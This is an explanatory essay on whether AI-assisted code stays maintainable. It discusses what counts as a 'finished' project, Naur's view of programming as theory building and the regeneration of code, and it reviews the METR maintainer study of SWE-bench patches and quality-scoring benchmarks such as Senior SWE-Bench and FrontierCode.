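# Is AI-Assisted Code Maintainable? Evidence, and What "Finished" Should Mean When Judging Coding Tools

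## The dispute and the terms needed to follow it

AI-assisted programming is writing software with tools built on large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and code and can generate both. Since 2021 these tools have advanced from completing lines of code to carrying out whole tasks, and many users report finishing work much faster. Most software, however, keeps changing long after its first release, as people fix it, add to it and adapt it to new environments. Maintainability is how easily and safely they can make these changes. Programmers disagree about whether AI helps or harms maintainability, and writing the first version faster does not settle the question.

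### The exchange of September 2025

In September 2025, users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, argued over an article about Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. In the article, *First attempt will be 95% garbage*, Vincent Quigley described using the tool for production work at the software company Sanity, where he manages engineers. He expected to throw away nearly all of its first attempt at a problem and about half of the second, and he treated the third as a starting point to refine. Even so, he reported shipping features two to three times faster. In the discussion, which kmelve (2025) opened under the title *A staff engineer's journey with Claude Code*, Quigley limited that claim to "specific tasks" and gave examples. One was a system that detects when a customer's usage crosses a billing threshold. Building it took him four days alongside other work, compared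 with an estimated ten days of undivided work without AI.

Another participant wanted stronger evidence: a recording of an independent programmer using the tool on a hard problem in an existing codebase, with the resulting code later running in production. M4v3R replied by pointing to their own game, described in *I AI-coded a tower defense game and documented the whole process*. M4v3R had more than 20 years of experience in software but none in games, and had made it in a week entirely with AI. M4v3R wrote that what mattered was finishing projects that would otherwise never get done. A critic answered that the problem lay in the "definition of finishing a project", and asked whether the code's author could support it, extend it, and work out where the bugs were when they showed up. The critic thought that in a professional setting the answer to all of these should likely be yes.

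The two sides were partly arguing about different things. A personal game can succeed even if nobody changes its code again, while a company depends on its billing system for years. So the critic's questions, though addressed to M4v3R, apply more strongly to Quigley's figure. Quigley does write that engineers at Sanity are responsible for the code they ship, and that he reviews AI-written code for maintainability. But "two to three times faster" is a count of features shipped, and it would be the same whether those features were later easy or hard to change.

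The critic's question about support concerns a related property, supportability, which is how well the people responsible for running software can diagnose its failures and restore service. Both supportability and maintainability depend a good deal on the keeper, meaning whoever must change and support the code later. The keeper may be the author, another developer, an AI tool working alone, or a person working with an AI tool.

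### Three generations of AI assistant

An AI assistant, in the broad sense, is any AI tool that helps a person write code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) sorts these tools into three generations. Completion tools, of which GitHub Copilot (2021) is the best known, suggest the next words or lines as the programmer types, based on nearby code. The programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. Chat tools arrived with ChatGPT in November 2022. The programmer describes a need in ordinary language and receives a whole function or more, which in early versions the programmer had to copy into the project by hand.

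Coding agents are the third generation. A person hands over a task, and the agent plans it, edits files, runs commands and tests, reads the errors and revises its work, repeating these steps until it meets a stopping condition. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) lists several early attempts from 2023, including AutoGPT, which could already write files and iterate. The underlying models were too weak. The best one at the time solved 1.96% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test made from real problems in open-source projects (projects whose code anyone may read). Practical agents came in 2025. According to Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced*, Anthropic released Claude Code in February, and OpenAI's Codex agent and an agent for GitHub Copilot followed in May.

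A finding about completion tools may not hold for agents because programmers work differently with each. A programmer who accepts suggestions line by line reads the code as it grows, while one who uses an agent may first see the code when it is complete, hundreds of lines at a time, with design decisions already in it. In *We don't write code anymore*, published nine months after his first article, Quigley observes that understanding used to come mostly from writing the code and that with agents it "is no longer automatic". Completion tools and agents could therefore affect maintainability in different ways, whether they harm it or help it.

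Some direct evidence indicates that results do not transfer. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) examined open-source projects that had adopted coding agents. According to the summary in *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), output rose a great deal where an agent was the project's first AI tool and hardly at all where the developers already had AI in their editors. Automated measures of code quality worsened in both groups. An average over all these projects would have misstated the gain in output for both groups.

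Product names don't reliably show which generation a tool belongs to. *Agentic Education* (2026) notes that Copilot and Cursor, an AI code editor that began with chat, have both become agents. Trials of Copilot from 2022 and 2026 therefore concern different tools with the same name.

The tools have also improved quickly since agents arrived. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that people have checked. Gradient Institute reports that the best models solved about a third of them in mid-2024 and roughly 95% two years later. METR, an evaluation organisation, wrote in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that even its updated set of test tasks contained relatively few that the latest models could not do. Daily practice has changed too, at least in some places. When Quigley asked his team, all engineers with ten or more years of experience, how much code they still wrote by hand,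 one of them said 1%. Much of the published research predates these changes. Borg and colleagues ran their experiment in late 2024 and say that it largely predates agents. Such studies can still be useful, but readers have to check which tools the participants had before applying the results to current ones.

### Maintenance, maintainability and debt

Software engineers usually sort maintenance into four kinds. In a program that calculates delivery charges for an online shop, corrective maintenance fixes faults, such as a charge on an order that should have shipped free. Adaptive maintenance keeps the program working when its surroundings change, such as when the courier replaces the system that supplies its prices. Perfective maintenance improves what already works, for example by adding an express option. Preventive maintenance removes a weakness before it causes a failure. If the same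 price appears in six places in the code, a developer might move it to one place so that a colleague can't later update only five of the six.

Borg and colleagues take their definition of maintainability from the 2011 edition of ISO 25010, an international standard for software quality. It is how effectively and how efficiently people can modify a system, whether to correct it, to improve it or to fit it to new conditions and requirements. Both adverbs matter, since a developer who makes a change in ten minutes and breaks something else has been efficient without being effective. The standard divides the property into five:

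- modularity, the degree to which a change in one part leaves the others alone;
- reusability, the degree to which a part can serve in more than one place;
- analysability, the ease of tracing a fault or foreseeing what a change will affect;
- modifiability, the ease of changing the code without introducing faults;
- testability, the ease of checking that the code does what it should.

This definition does not provide a single number, so researchers have to choose a proxy. Borg and colleagues timed developers as they added features to other people's code, reasoning that more maintainable code should take less effort to extend. Other researchers count suspicious patterns in the code or track how soon someone rewrites it. Each measure misses something, and they can disagree about the same program.

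Technical debt means shortcuts in the design or code that save time now but make later changes harder or, in bad cases, impossible. The price copied into six places is a small example, because copying it took seconds but every later price change requires a search for the copies. Such shortcuts can be sensible for a shop that closes next month, since nobody will have to deal with them later. The blog post *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects*, by a programmer whose projects last for decades, holds that code quality matters only in the long run, and so not for software that people use for a week and discard. A related worry, cognitive debt, concerns people rather than code. It is the gap between what people understand of their software and what they need to understand to work on it.

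### How changes enter a codebase, and how tools inspect them

Developers keep a project's files in a repository, which also records every change made to them. To change the shared code, someone submits a pull request, a proposed change that others can read and comment on. A maintainer, who has authority over the project, then either rejects the change or merges it into the shared code. Agents now submit pull requests on a large scale. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) cites a count of more than 456,000 from five leading agents in six months, across more than 61,000 repositories.

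Most teams run automated tests before merging a change. A regression test checks that what worked before the change still works after it. These tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test, and code can pass all of them and still be hard to read.

Static analysis inspects the code without running it. A program searches the text for patterns that tend to cause trouble, such as duplicated passages or variables that nothing uses, and reports each as a warning. One common measure, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through a piece of code. For simple code it equals the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. Here are three lines from the delivery program:

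```
if weight > 20: charge = charge + 9
if express: charge = charge + 5
return charge
```

There are two decisions, so the complexity is 3. In general, if you draw a single function as a flow chart with N boxes and E arrows, its complexity is E − N + 2. This chart has five boxes (two decisions, two additions and the return) and six arrows, and 6 − 5 + 2 is again 3. A parcel can take four routes through these lines, since it may be heavy or light and express or ordinary, but the measure counts only three because the fourth recombines steps from the others. More paths generally mean more cases for a keeper to think about and test. But the number doesn't show whether the names make sense or whether the charge is right, and a long program has more decisions than a short one simply because it does more.

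### Study designs

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to groups randomly, so that skill, motivation and everything else differ between the groups only by chance. If the outcomes then differ by more than chance would readily explain, the treatment is the likely cause. An observational comparison uses groups as they already are. Projects that adopt agents may be younger or busier than those that don't, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they have recorded. Borg and colleagues used both designs. They first compared developers who built a feature with and without AI, and found that the median completion time was 30.7% shorter with AI. They treat this comparison as observational. They then randomly assigned new developers to extend the resulting code without AI, in what they describe as the first randomised trial aimed at the maintainability of AI-assisted code.

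A confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. The interval's width matters a great deal in this subject. For example, a study might find that developers took 5% longer to change AI-assisted code, with an interval from 20% less time to 30% more. That study would have found no clear harm, but it would not have ruled out serious harm.

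### Where the clock stops

Studies of speed typically measure the time from when a developer receives a task until the code works or the developer submits it. Their results vary widely. In one trial that Borg and colleagues review, freelance programmers finished 55.8% faster with Copilot, while Gradient Institute cites a 2025 METR trial in which experienced developers were 19% slower with AI on code they knew well. Even if all such trials agreed, they would leave the critic's questions open, because maintenance begins after the period they measure.

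Quigley's billing example shows how much the missing part can matter. If his estimate is right, the feature took four days instead of ten, a saving of six. Suppose, for illustration, that the feature would have needed 30 days of repairs and extensions over its life if he had written it by hand. If that later work takes 20% longer with the AI-assisted version, the extra six days cancel the saving. If it takes 20% less time, the saving doubles to twelve days, and the speed measurement is the same either way.

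Fast early progress isn't neutral evidence about maintainability. Technical debt consists of shortcuts that save time early, so some of what makes a first version quick to build may also make later versions slow. The blog post *Failing Faster* describes this happening in one project. With Claude, new features came at an "intoxicating" pace for a week. In the second week, each feature took longer, changes broke things that had worked, and repairs sometimes went in circles, although the author had been reviewing the changes throughout. A study that ended after seven days would have recorded only the fast progress. This is one person's experience, so it can't show how often the same thing happens to others.

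Later costs are not necessarily high, because agents can do maintenance too. If they make repairs cheap enough, untidy code may matter less than it used to. Simon Willison (2026) quotes Laurie Voss arguing that the cost of reviewing, fixing and operating code is falling along with the cost of writing it. He also quotes someone at Anthropic who wants production code written by Claude to meet a higher standard than code written by a person. To test Voss's forecast or check whether code meets that standard, someone has to keep measuring after the first version works.

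## Deciding what counts as a finished project

How long to keep measuring depends on what "finished" means, and programmers already used the word in different ways fifty years ago. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) drew on his years managing IBM's OS/360 operating system to explain occasional newspaper stories about two programmers in a garage outdoing large teams. The two programmers had finished a program that they could run on their own machine, while a large team had to deliver a product that anybody could run, test, repair and extend. The critic on Hacker News wanted only the code's author to be able to do much the same things.

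Brooks's rule of thumb was that a product costs at least three times as much as a debugged program that does the same job. If an AI assistant halves the cost of the program and does nothing for the rest, the program costs 0.5 instead of 1 and the product costs 2.5 instead of 3, a saving of a sixth. An assistant that also helps with testing and documentation would save more. The ratio is one manager's estimate from the mainframe era, but the calculation shows how a true claim about a program can mislead someone who needs a product.

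### Five definitions in use

Under the weakest definition, a project is finished when it runs for its author. A stricter definition requires the project to pass its automated tests, which cover many cases and which anyone can rerun, but maintainers still reject some code that passes.

Many teams go further and write down what "done" means. Scrum is a framework that organises a team's work into periods called Sprints. *The Scrum Guide* (Schwaber and Sutherland, 2020) requires each team to have a Definition of Done, a formal description of the quality that an addition to the product must reach. If an item falls short, the team can't release it or even present it at the Sprint's review, and it goes back on the list of future work. The guide leaves the contents of the definition to the organisation or the team, so the standard can vary widely between companies. *AI Broke Your Definition of Done*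 (Watson, 2026) gives a typical list: a colleague has reviewed the code, the tests pass, the feature meets its requirements, the documentation is current, and the code is running in production. Nothing in such a list requires anyone to have changed the code later. However, Scrum makes the same team responsible for maintenance and operation, which gives its members a reason to set a high standard.

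Watson, who has founded three software companies, thinks even this is too early to call a project finished. He would wait until the team has confirmed that the customer's problem is solved, and he cites a study by the analytics company Pendo in which 80% of features were rarely or never used. His standard tests whether a feature is useful, and a useful feature can still be very hard to change. But usefulness also affects maintenance, because maintainers have to look after the features that nobody uses.

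Google has a separate check for software that people depend on. Its site reliability engineers, who specialise in keeping services running, carry out a production readiness review before they take over a service. *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model*, a chapter from the first edition of Google's book on the subject, gives sample questions, such as whether an update could affect an unreasonably large share of the system at once, whether the service reports its errors to a central log, and whether someone gets an alert when users' requests fail. The reviewers also study recent incidents. They then train the rest of their team with design overviews and hands-on exercises, and the original developers stay available to advise. The process therefore checks directly whether the software can be supported and gives its new maintainers practice. It is also expensive, and Google acknowledges that many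 of its services don't need high reliability. Grafana Labs (2021) adapted the process for a smaller company, where the product teams often run their own software.

Under the strictest definition, a project is finished only when there is a record of its maintainers using, changing and repairing the software. This is close to what Abseil's online edition of *Software Engineering at Google* calls sustainability, the ability to react to any valuable change throughout the software's expected life, but a record shows that maintainers have used that ability. The work continues even after a project meets this definition. Google's *SRE Engagement Model* divides a service's life into seven phases, and the last one begins only when the service has no users and engineers have shut it down.

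| Definition | Evidence it demands | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| It runs for its author | One successful run | No wait |
| It passes its tests | A test run that others can repeat | Usually minutes or hours |
| It meets the Definition of Done | A completed checklist, usually with a colleague's review | Within a Sprint, so a month at most |
| It passes a readiness review | Answers about monitoring and failures, and trained keepers | Two or three quarters at Google, with two or three engineers |
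| Its keepers have used, changed and repaired it | A log of real changes and faults, with the time each took and what broke | Often months or years |

A team can shorten the last wait with a drill, in which the keeper makes a realistic change and finds a fault that a colleague planted. A drill tests only the changes that somebody thought of, but the team can run one in the first week.

### One small program under all five

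Suppose the owner of the online shop has a coding agent write her delivery-charge program on a Monday. She enters an order for a heavy parcel and sees the right charge. The agent writes four tests, covering light and heavy parcels sent by ordinary and express delivery, and all four pass. The project is now finished under the two weakest definitions.

Her Definition of Done requires a second person to check the code. A friend compares it with the courier's price list and notices that the courier charges extra from 20 kg upwards, while the code adds the charge only above 20 kg. None of the tests used a parcel of exactly 20 kg. The program is unfinished until she corrects one line and adds a fifth test.

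A readiness review would cover what happens when the courier's price system doesn't respond. In that case, the program charges nothing for delivery and records no error, so the owner would find out about the missing charges from her accounts. She has the agent add a log and an alert, and the program passes the review on Wednesday.

In March the courier introduces a surcharge for islands. The freelancer who now maintains the site adds it to the checkout and the invoice, unaware that the refund form has its own copy of the charging rules. For a week, islanders who return goods get too little money back. A careful reviewer might have spotted the copies on the first day, but this is the first time the program has been judged by what happens when someone changes the code. If the freelancer had finished in an hour and broken nothing, that would have counted in the program's favour, though a single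 change is weak evidence either way.

### Naur's argument that programs can die

The freelancer had the complete code and still didn't know something important about it. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) argues that this is normal, because the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and the code and its documents are secondary. Naur called this understanding a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People who have a theory of something can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have a theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece of code deals with and why it is written that way. They can also see how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and so where a change belongs.

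Naur supported this with two cases from industry. In the first, a group of programmers set out to extend another group's compiler. They had the annotated code, full documentation and advice from the original group. Even so, in several major cases they proposed patches that would have wrecked the design, overlooking facilities they should have used and that the documentation discussed at length. The original group saw the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over without that advice, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure useless. The second case was an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. Programmers who had worked on it for years diagnosed faults mostly from memory and the annotated code. Customers' programmers, who had the documentation, regularly got stuck on problems that the longtime programmers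 could easily clear up.

On this basis, Naur considered a program alive while a team that has its theory controls the changes, and dead once that team breaks up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results. Its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. A program could therefore pass all its tests after it died, and so could one that an agent built for a person who never learned how it worked.

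Naur also claimed that rebuilding a theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible". Two cases can't establish that, and he softened the claim by allowing that a revival may, with a lot of effort, produce a different theory. The weaker claim, that documents leave out much of what keepers need, has better support and is enough to matter here. It also fits Google's practice of having developers train the new keepers and stay on to advise them, which is close to the apprenticeship Naur recommended.

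### A project rebuilt after a month

Lalit Maganti reached this point with his own software, syntaqlite, a set of tools for people who write queries for the SQLite database. Hacker News users discussed his case in April 2026. *Eight years of wanting, three months of building with AI* (Maganti, 2026) explains that he had put the project off for eight years because it was hard and tedious. SQLite has no formal specification for parsing its language, and he would have to handle each of the more than 400 rules in its grammar.

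Through most of January he left nearly all the design and all the coding to Claude Code. By the end of the month he had a working parser, which analyses the structure of a query, along with a formatter, a web page for trying them out and more than 500 tests. He then reviewed the code in detail and found "complete spaghetti", with functions scattered across files without a clear plan and some files thousands of lines long. He didn't understand large parts of the code that extracted the rules from SQLite. The program solved the immediate problem, but he judged it too fragile for the larger tools he had in mind.

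The agent that wrote the code had also written most of the tests, and the tests had given him false comfort. Several times he thought of a new test case and realised that a component's whole design was wrong.

He threw everything away and started again, mostly in a different programming language, Rust. This time he made the design decisions himself, reviewed every change and had the agent restructure the code after each large batch. He still lost track of details several times, and he got into the habit of reading new code immediately and asking how he would have written it. The first public version, 0.1, came out in mid-March, after about 250 hours of work in all.

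The January version ran and passed its tests, but Maganti found it inadequate once he considered what he would need to do next as its maintainer. It took him a month and a careful reading to find this out, whereas maintenance records can take years to reveal such problems. He doesn't regard AI as the mistake, and he credits it with the project's existence and with extras such as editor extensions and documentation. The discarded version had also proved that his approach could work. He was writing only a few weeks after the release, too early to know how well the second version would hold up over years of changes.

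### Choosing the definition

Anyone judging a claim that a project is finished can define "finished" in five steps, preferably before looking at how the project turned out. Someone who has already looked may be tempted to pick a definition that gives the answer they expected.

1. Estimate how long people will use the software. According to *Software Engineering*, a set of notes on the Google book, the longest-lived code lasts at least 100,000 times as long as the shortest-lived. For a script that someone needs for an hour, that ratio gives a life of more than eleven years at the other end.
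2. List who will use it, including other programs that rely on its output.
3. Work out what a failure would cost, and who would bear that cost.
4. Name the keeper. "The team" is too vague if the one person who understands the code is about to leave.
5. Choose the weakest definition that covers those answers, and set a date to check again.

The code for a chart that one person makes for one meeting only has to run. Software that a team keeps adding to needs at least a Definition of Done, ideally one that requires a colleague to explain or change the new code without the author's help. A service whose failure would hurt many people also needs a readiness review. If it has to last for years, any judgment of it is provisional until its maintainers have a record of changes and repairs.

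The delivery program should last for years, and its mistakes cost customers a few pounds each, so the owner can reasonably settle for a Definition of Done and a short version of the readiness questions, then judge the program again after the freelancer's first few changes. By the same steps, M4v3R's game was finished when people could play it. Quigley's four days cover only the first version of his billing feature.

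### Software that nobody intends to keep

Many people object that personal or disposable software needs no long-term standard, and they are largely right. Even Oren Eini, who wrote *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects*, doesn't usually look at the code an agent writes for a one-off job. If he needs it again six months later, he finds it easier to generate a new version than to repair the old one.

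Code that is used only briefly can still do lasting damage, however. A script that merges two customer databases may run only once and destroy records that the company needs for decades. The developer can ignore maintainability but should test the script thoroughly and keep a backup of the data.

Forecasts of how long a program will be used can also be wrong. Naur observed that using a program gives people ideas for other things it should do, so a successful throwaway tool tends to attract requests. Skipping the stricter checks may have been sensible when the owner was the only user, but she should reconsider when a second person starts relying on the program, or when she first asks for a change that she can't check herself.

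### Regenerating code instead of maintaining it

In *Regenerative Software*, Fowler, a software developer and investor, argues that if generating code is cheap enough, maintainers might replace it whenever they need something different. He thinks the habit of preserving old code now creates technical debt. His proposal requires boundaries between components that outlast any particular version of the code, and tests that define correct behaviour independently of it.

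Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, tried the idea on a small scale. He had a language model write a 926-word specification of a coding agent. Claude Code turned it into a working agent, which then produced another working agent from the same specification. Monperrus checked both by hand against the text. He concludes that people should review and preserve the specification rather than the code, since they can regenerate the code at any time. He also says this of a million-line codebase that three to seven engineers built with OpenAI's Codex in five months, writing none of the code by hand, but he reports no attempt to regenerate it. He leaves open whether the method works for specifications of 10,000 or 100,000 words.

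His experiment shows that two programs can both satisfy a short specification. When software is already in use, a new version also has to match the old one in ways the specification leaves out. In *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, Eini cites Hyrum's Law, which holds that once a system has enough users, every observable behavior will have somebody depending on it, whatever the documentation promises. Suppose a new version of the delivery program rounds the charge for each item, where the old one rounded only the total. Both versions match the specification, but the shop's accounts no longer agree with its receipts.

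Eini also argues that weeks of careful correction have shaped the old code, and that a fresh version discards that guidance unless someone wrote it down. The new version also has to earn again the trust that the old code gained by surviving real use. Fowler accepts at least part of this, writing in a post called *The Implementation Remembers* that mature systems contain lessons nobody recorded, in details such as their time limits and their rules for retrying after a failure.

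Naur thought it better to discard a dead program and solve the problem afresh than to revive its text, and he expected this to cost no more, and possibly less. His reason was that the new programmers would build their own theory as they worked, so his view supports Fowler less than it may seem to. An owner who has an agent regenerate the code without following what it does gets new text but doesn't understand the program any better.

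The case for regenerating code is therefore strongest for small components with clear boundaries, thorough tests and few users who depend on the old version's unintended behavior. In those cases, regeneration can replace much of the work of maintaining the code. Somebody still has to maintain the specification and the tests, so it still matters who that is and whether they can tell when either is wrong.

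### Agents as the keepers

Naur's argument is a reason to think that a person still needs to understand the code, even if agents will be changing it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) reasons from Naur's argument that a model cannot learn a theory that is mainly in the programmer's head, so the programmer must keep all of it in mind. Monperrus is more hopeful about what code can hold. In *Knowledge as Code* (2026), he argues that code, like a book, keeps knowledge outside any one person's mind, and that unlike a book it lets a machine check whether that knowledge is valid.

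This works well for facts that a program can test. In one of Monperrus's examples, a program calculates the dose from a radiotherapy machine whose output drifts over time. A test takes a new measurement and fails when the stored figure no longer fits, whereas a sentence in a manual would just go out of date. Reasons are harder to preserve this way. A test can check that the refund form gives the right amount, but a later agent can't learn from it why the designer rejected a simpler arrangement. Maganti points out that writing down every such decision takes a great deal of work, and that no automatic check can confirm that the notes captured what matters.

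Experiments are needed to show how well agents maintain code, but a definition of "finished" that names an agent as the keeper should specify which model. Monperrus found that earlier and smaller models failed at his regeneration task, so one model's success is weak evidence that another will succeed. A fair trial also starts a new session with only what was saved in the project, because the agent that built the program may still have useful information in its current session.

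Eini doubts that adding a second agent to review the first solves the problem, because someone still has to specify clearly what the system should do. The delivery program's owner can let an agent make every change if she can state the charging rules and check the results. She should also know who will take over when the agent can't find a fault. If that is the freelancer, he is a keeper too, and the code has to be clear enough for him.

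## Checking whether code that passes its tests would be accepted

Code can pass every test and still fail a Definition of Done that requires a colleague's approval. To find out how often this happens with AI-written code, researchers have shown maintainers patches (sets of edits to a codebase) that had already passed the tests. The main study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark the best models now solve almost all of.

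### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or request) that developers resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue's text and the project's code from before the fix, and it edits the files without seeing the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the grader then runs two groups of tests, and a patch must pass both. Tests in the first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the agent solved the problem. The second group contains regression tests, which passed both before and after the fix.

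The delivery-charge program shows what this can miss. Suppose the issue reports that parcels of exactly 20 kg escape the surcharge. One agent changes `weight > 20` to `weight >= 20`. Another leaves that line alone and adds a new one:

```
if weight == 20: charge = charge + 9
```

Both patches charge every parcel correctly and pass every test. But the second adds technical debt, because the surcharge now stands in two places.

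The tests can also be too strict. To choose the 500 tasks, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 from the original SWE-bench, and they removed 68.3%. One removed task required a warning in the exact words the project's developers had settled on in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

### Maintainers review the patches that passed

In March 2026 METR published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation generator Sphinx, and one maintains the testing tool pytest. The pull requests addressed 95 issues and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they do with real contributions, and accepted each pull request or requested changes and gave a reason. METR did not tell them whether a person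 or an AI had written it, though they may sometimes have guessed.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged, and accepted only about 68% of them. They rated about 85% as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable, so most of the rejected patches were close, and reviewers evidently differ over the final details.

The raw acceptance rates for AI patches therefore understate their quality relative to human work, since maintainers would accept only about 68% of a model's patches even if they were exactly as good as the human ones. METR corrects for this by dividing each acceptance rate by the human one, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. The grader's scores need no correction because every human patch passes it.

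The 68% is also uncertain because it is based on only 47 patches. A rough 95% interval runs from 55% to 81%, which would put the same model between 42% and 62%. METR's error estimates don't include this uncertainty.

After the correction, the grader's pass rate averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate, with a standard error of 2.7 (a 95% interval of roughly 19 to 30 points). Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed, even after allowing for noise in their decisions. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest.

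Not all of this gap concerns maintainability. Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's standards, which METR recorded as poor code quality. Others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem, faults the tests had missed. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4's patches were accepted barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures were due to code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 had 61 patches that passed the tests and Sonnet 4.5 had 63, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models.

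METR also looked at whether the gap was growing, but calls the evidence weak. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, though with a standard error of 5.5, this could easily be chance. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that were the best available at release. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

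### What the design of the study favoured

Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. Some rejected patches may have needed only a small correction, and METR does not claim that agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. It expects better prompting would fix many of the quality problems.

Other choices helped the agents. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests because nobody had told the agents to write any, although a real project might well reject a patch without tests. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks that normally run on a pull request, because the code was too old for those checks. Instead, METR told them that the patches had passed a grader built from tests.

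The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The 24 points therefore apply to agents from 2024 and 2025, and the figure for current agents could be quite different.

The changes were also small. The human fixes averaged about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025). In that earlier study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks, and 38% of its solutions passed the maintainers' tests, give or take 19 points. METR's staff reviewed 15 pull requests by hand and judged none ready to merge. Larger changes may fail review more often because they contain more design decisions, but the two studies can't establish this because they also used different models and reviewers.

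### Faults in the tests themselves

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 138 tasks (27.6% of the 500) that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 tasks, had tests that rejected working solutions.

This affects METR's result, because METR assumed maintainers would reject every patch the grader rejected. It checked 31 of those patches and found a valid one for only one of 27 issues, but it didn't choose the patches randomly. If the grader rejected good patches more often than this sample suggests, the true gap is smaller than 24 points. This doesn't affect the finding about patches that passed.

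Another problem is that the benchmark's solutions are published, so models may have seen them in training. Brand and Denain, reviewing the benchmark for the research group Epoch AI, rate this contamination risk as high. They also note that the benchmark consists mostly of simple bug fixes in familiar projects.

OpenAI had recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests required details that weren't in the instructions, while others checked so little that incomplete fixes passed.

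### Scoring quality as well as function

Newer benchmarks try to build the reviewer's judgment into the grade. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects, with instructions that read like a message from a colleague. It reports two results. The basic solve rate is the share of attempts that behave correctly. The tasteful solve rate counts only those that also pass checks on code quality, including whether the patch is bloated and whether it follows the project's habits. A selection from the leaderboard in late 2026 shows how the two can diverge:

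| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Share of working solutions that were also tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 56.4% | 27.7% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |

Opus 5 leads narrowly on basic solves and Opus 5.5 on tasteful ones. Gemini 4 Argon produced working code much more often than Opus 4.8 but had no advantage on tasteful solves. Small differences mean little because each task is worth about one percentage point.

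Taste scores can also move when the model hasn't changed. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported that in early July GPT-5.5 came first of four models on basic solves, with 56.8%, and last on tasteful ones, with 15.9%. Three weeks later its tasteful rate was 29.5%. By then Snorkel AI had changed the judges, added tasks to the default set and run each model three times (Ehrenberg, 2026, *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*), so it's hard to tell what caused the jump. The ranking reversal in the first results was at least partly due to how the benchmark was set up.

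### Using an AI to judge taste

The judges are two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which each compare a patch with an expert's solution to the same task. They score the patch's quality, including whether it is as small as it could be and whether the approach is sound, and how well it fits the style and structure of the surrounding code. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) averages their scores and passes any patch above 2 out of 5. In a talk on the benchmark, lead researcher Henry Ehrenberg compared this threshold to a grade above a D. The threshold therefore filters out poor code, but a patch can count toward the tasteful rate without being especially good.

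An AI judge can grade thousands of patches, which no maintainer would do. However, it usually reads code without running it, and Ehrenberg warned that a solution can look plausible to such a judge even if it doesn't compile. Senior SWE-Bench runs separate tests to address this. Correcting for a judge whose preferences differ from those of developers is harder. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) examines such differences and includes a case in which a developer and the AI judge preferred different solutions. Snorkel AI says it calibrated its judges against human reviewers, which should reduce the problem.

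A judge may also favour code from models like itself. Snorkel AI moved from one judge to two partly for this reason. But the two judges and the top nine models in the tasteful ranking all come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Averaging the judges' results could cancel a preference for one company over the other and still leave Google's models at a disadvantage. Gemini 4 Argon ranks fifth on basic solves and tenth on tasteful ones, which could reflect either bias or worse code. Human reviewers who didn't know which model wrote each patch could show which.

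### FrontierCode and its owner

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, took a different approach by asking maintainers to write the grading criteria. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task, drawn from projects they maintain. They marked some criteria as blockers, meaning they wouldn't merge a patch that failed one. Such a patch scores zero. Any other patch is scored on how many of the criteria it meets, weighted by importance. Ordinary tests check behaviour, and an AI judge assesses qualities such as readability. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because tests that pass there can't be detecting the fault.

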